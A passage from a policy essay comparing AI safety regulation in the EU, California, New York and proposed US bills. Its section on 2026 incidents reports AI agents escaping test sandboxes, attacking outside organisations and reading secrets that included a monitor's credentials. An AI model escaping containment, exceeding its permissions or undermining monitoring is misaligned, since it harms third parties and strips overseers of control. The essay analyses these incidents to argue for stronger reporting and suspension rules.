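An introductory recital in the Code welcomes developers who can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient, and says others should then consider adopting the same method. The recital does not explain how a developer would demonstrate this or who would decide, so it encourages alternatives without setting up a procedure.

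An appendix pairs each security objective with a listed measure, which a developer may replace with another that achieves the same objective. For instance, one objective is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, and the listed measure is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. A developer might instead run the model on computers with no connection to any outside network. It would then have to explain in its Model Report, the safety document it sends to the AI Office for each model, how this achieves the objective.

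This resembles an alternative under DO-178C, except that the developer does not need the assessor's agreement first. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The Office sees each developer's general safety framework earlier, but the framework only has to describe the methods at a high level.

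The timing matters because, as Kotowski and colleagues pointed out, precautions can be expensive to add to a finished product. A frontier model can take months to train, so an objection raised at launch may be very expensive to act on. Early talks between the Office and developers could reduce the problem, but the Code does not require such talks before a developer uses an alternative.

The Code also recognises equivalent *models*. A developer can skip outside evaluation and some other duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

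- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases;
- no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

A reference model must normally have completed the Code's full risk assessment. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model may therefore avoid outside testing because it resembles an older model that never had any. The Nimrod's long record gave false reassurance, and even the oldest reference models have much shorter records.

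### Who signed, and who needs another route

Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow the Code, while Meta declined and complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic, Google and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta had to do the same for every duty that applied to its models.

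The alternative route therefore has at least two likely users. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on either company's methods, so outsiders cannot tell what it considers adequate. Like Airbus before DO-333, developers considering this route have no published criteria or earlier case to cite.

The European Commission encourages developers to sign the Code, telling them that it will reduce their administrative burden and give them "more legal certainty" than other methods. The offer is reasonable, since the AI Office can assess many signatories against one text more easily than it can assess a separate argument from each. But it also gives a developer with a better method a reason not to use that method. Developers who refuse to sign may have better methods or may want to do less, and without published decisions nobody outside the Commission can tell which.

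### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California gives developers even more choice. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, including security, outside evaluation and internal use of models, but does not set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework.

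This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it may also discourage ambitious ones. Suppose one developer promises to halt any test in which a model leaves its sandbox, and another promises only to "respond appropriately". If both let such a test continue, the state has a much stronger case against the first developer. Developers might still make specific promises to win customers or to meet the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers.

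SB 53 also allows a form of alternative compliance. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to or stricter than its own, and developers may then follow the federal rule instead. The state makes this judgement once for all developers, which takes less work and is more consistent than judging a separate proposal from each.

New York's RAISE Act is much like SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally gives them 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027, so it has no results yet. Illinois's law goes further by explicitly covering the development of models as well as their release, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site. The commentary notes, however, that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment, and that the states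 cover earlier work indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

These are mostly what the National Academies call macro-means laws, like the planning laws under which the factories Bennear studied cut their toxic releases. Factories can measure their releases, but AI developers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so a state could not easily tell whether writing a framework had made a model safer.

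### Bills that would let the government refuse

Several members of the US Congress want an assessor with more power. Three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models and can block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none has become law.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses the safety methods? | Must a government approve the model before release? |
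|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code | Mostly the developer, apart from some listed security measures | No, but the Commission can restrict a model on the market |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, in its own framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Mostly the developer, since the bill has no binding federal safety standards | No general approval, but the government could block a dangerous model |
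| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Not settled by the approval requirement itself | Yes, for advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, with government evaluators inside the company | The government could block a dangerous model |

These proposals show that strict control does not require detailed prescription. A government can let developers choose their methods and still refuse a model if it finds the evidence weak. Aviation already works somewhat like this. But the power to refuse is useful only if the assessor can recognise an unsafe model, and there is no published estimate of how often an AI assessor would miss one.

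### Whether anyone can compare the results

When developers write their own frameworks, similar words can describe different levels of danger. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces the law partly against definitions that developers supply and that are hard to compare. A developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These decisions affect the result, but developers do not have to disclose them as decisions.

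The number of attempts a company allows in testing can determine whether a model reaches a risk tier. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a difficult hacking task on each independent attempt. With ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the tier is defined as "can complete the task", a company that allows one attempt will probably place the model below the tier, while a company that allows ten will probably place it in the tier. The Code calls for state-of-the-art efforts to bring out what a model can do, but it does not set the number of attempts.

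Its reporting rules help to some extent. A Model Report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, five samples have only a 23 per cent chance of including an example. The AI Office can request more samples, but it needs a reason to think it should.

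*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent, so the freedom to write different frameworks had produced some ideas worth copying. But the scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company with a low score could follow its framework more closely than one with a high score.

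Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim. Developers would have to disclose their choices but could still make them as they liked. In the hacking example, both companies would state how many attempts they allowed, so readers could see why their results differed. This would preserve flexibility while removing one of its main drawbacks, though someone would have to update the taxonomy as methods changed.

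### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting with flexible requirements. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a specific test for dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They would write a few rules immediately and expect the system to become more rule-based over time.

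They are unusually open about what this advice depends on. Their seven assumptions are that:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are nevertheless better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules;
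- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues say that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The first three are easy to accept for a technology this young. The last is plausible for very large companies but less so for small ones, which often struggled with goal-based requirements in the industries that Decker reviewed.

If developers have reason to choose cheap safeguards and regulators know too little to spot them, principles will amount to self-regulation. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to prevent this, so their proposal needs the regulator to become competent quickly, as Britain's offshore regulator had to after Piper Alpha. A government that adopted the principles but postponed the hiring would lack that oversight.

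Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers, so the law should require each company to run its own system for managing risk. The company would be like a person walking a dog on a leash, giving the AI room to explore while remaining responsible for controlling it. The weak point is that the company could let go of the leash, so an outside auditor has to check that it is still managing the risk.

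One argument for writing rules earlier is that they can cover practices that are already well understood, as the Code's encryption requirement does, without waiting for agreement on everything else. Rules also work better against developers who leave out a precaution and later argue that adding it would be too expensive. And a sudden, very large harm would leave no time for the gradual learning that the principles-first approach depends on. But there are few frontier developers, which by Kaplow's reasoning weakens the economic case for rules. Rules written for one generation of models might also suit the next one poorly.

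These positions are closer than they sound. Schuett and colleagues accept some early rules, and few advocates of rules think anyone could now write a complete manual for making a frontier model safe. The two sides disagree mainly about which requirements are ready to be prescribed. One candidate comes from the incidents of 2026.

### Models that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Huxiu's commentary lists a similar escape by Meta's Muse Spark model.

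OpenAI's case is the best documented because the company published a technical report. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were using a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the network using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

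OpenAI had chosen reasonable kinds of safeguard, including a sandbox, a monitor and people on call. The monitor worked, but Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several warning signs. The failure resembles the misread pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, where people also had the measurement but no outside rule specifying which result required them to stop.

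Such a rule would be fairly easy to write for AI tests. It could require a developer to suspend an evaluation whenever a model reaches an outside network without permission, and to restart only after someone independent of the test agrees. The rule would follow from the purpose of a sandbox, which is to keep the model inside, so justifying it doesn't require hindsight. How much it disrupted testing would depend on how often harmless faults triggered a suspension. Developers could still choose the sandbox, the monitor and nearly everything else.

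The Code does not contain this rule. It lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. A model that attacks outsiders while its own files stay in place is a different danger, which the Code covers under its broader duties to control cyber risks and loss of control. An escape that does no serious harm would probably count as a "near miss", which can oblige a developer to reconsider its risk assessment. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself. So even on a generous reading of the Code, OpenAI might not have had to tell EU regulators about the escape it noticed in May.

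The outside review was also limited. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. To its credit, OpenAI itself disclosed the warnings from May and June, but the reviewers were not asked to judge how the company had handled them.

These cases suggest that a developer can choose sensible safeguards and still override them when nobody outside the company has to agree. They cannot show whether flexible rules cause more escapes than strict ones would. Signatories of the Code and a company that refused to sign it all had incidents, and no frontier developer works under detailed prescriptive rules that would allow a comparison. The cases also include only incidents that became public.

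### Who had to report what

The law also may not have covered all the models involved. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. MLex (2026) describes a related exemption for research and testing that does not cover tests in the real world. Legislators probably did not anticipate a test that starts in a sandbox and reaches another company's servers.

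GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased internal research model both took part in the attack on Hugging Face, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI found that the research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

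A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv, the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so the missing report does not by itself prove a breach.

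California's law might not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident either. Most of SB 53's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena concluded that governments need stronger requirements to share information. Reporting is one of the least burdensome things to prescribe, because a clear duty to report every escape would not restrict how anyone builds or tests a model. Regulators who hope to turn principles into rules also need the reports to learn from.

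### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and runs cases that may end in a fine. By the end of August the Office had sent its first requests for information, to more than 30 developers according to Huxiu.

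OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

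In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far.

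On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company had set out how its safety work matched the Code. If the Commission opens a case, it will have to decide how much weight to give a developer's own account of its compliance, and whether safeguards that looked adequate in written form were adequate when staff let the test continue.
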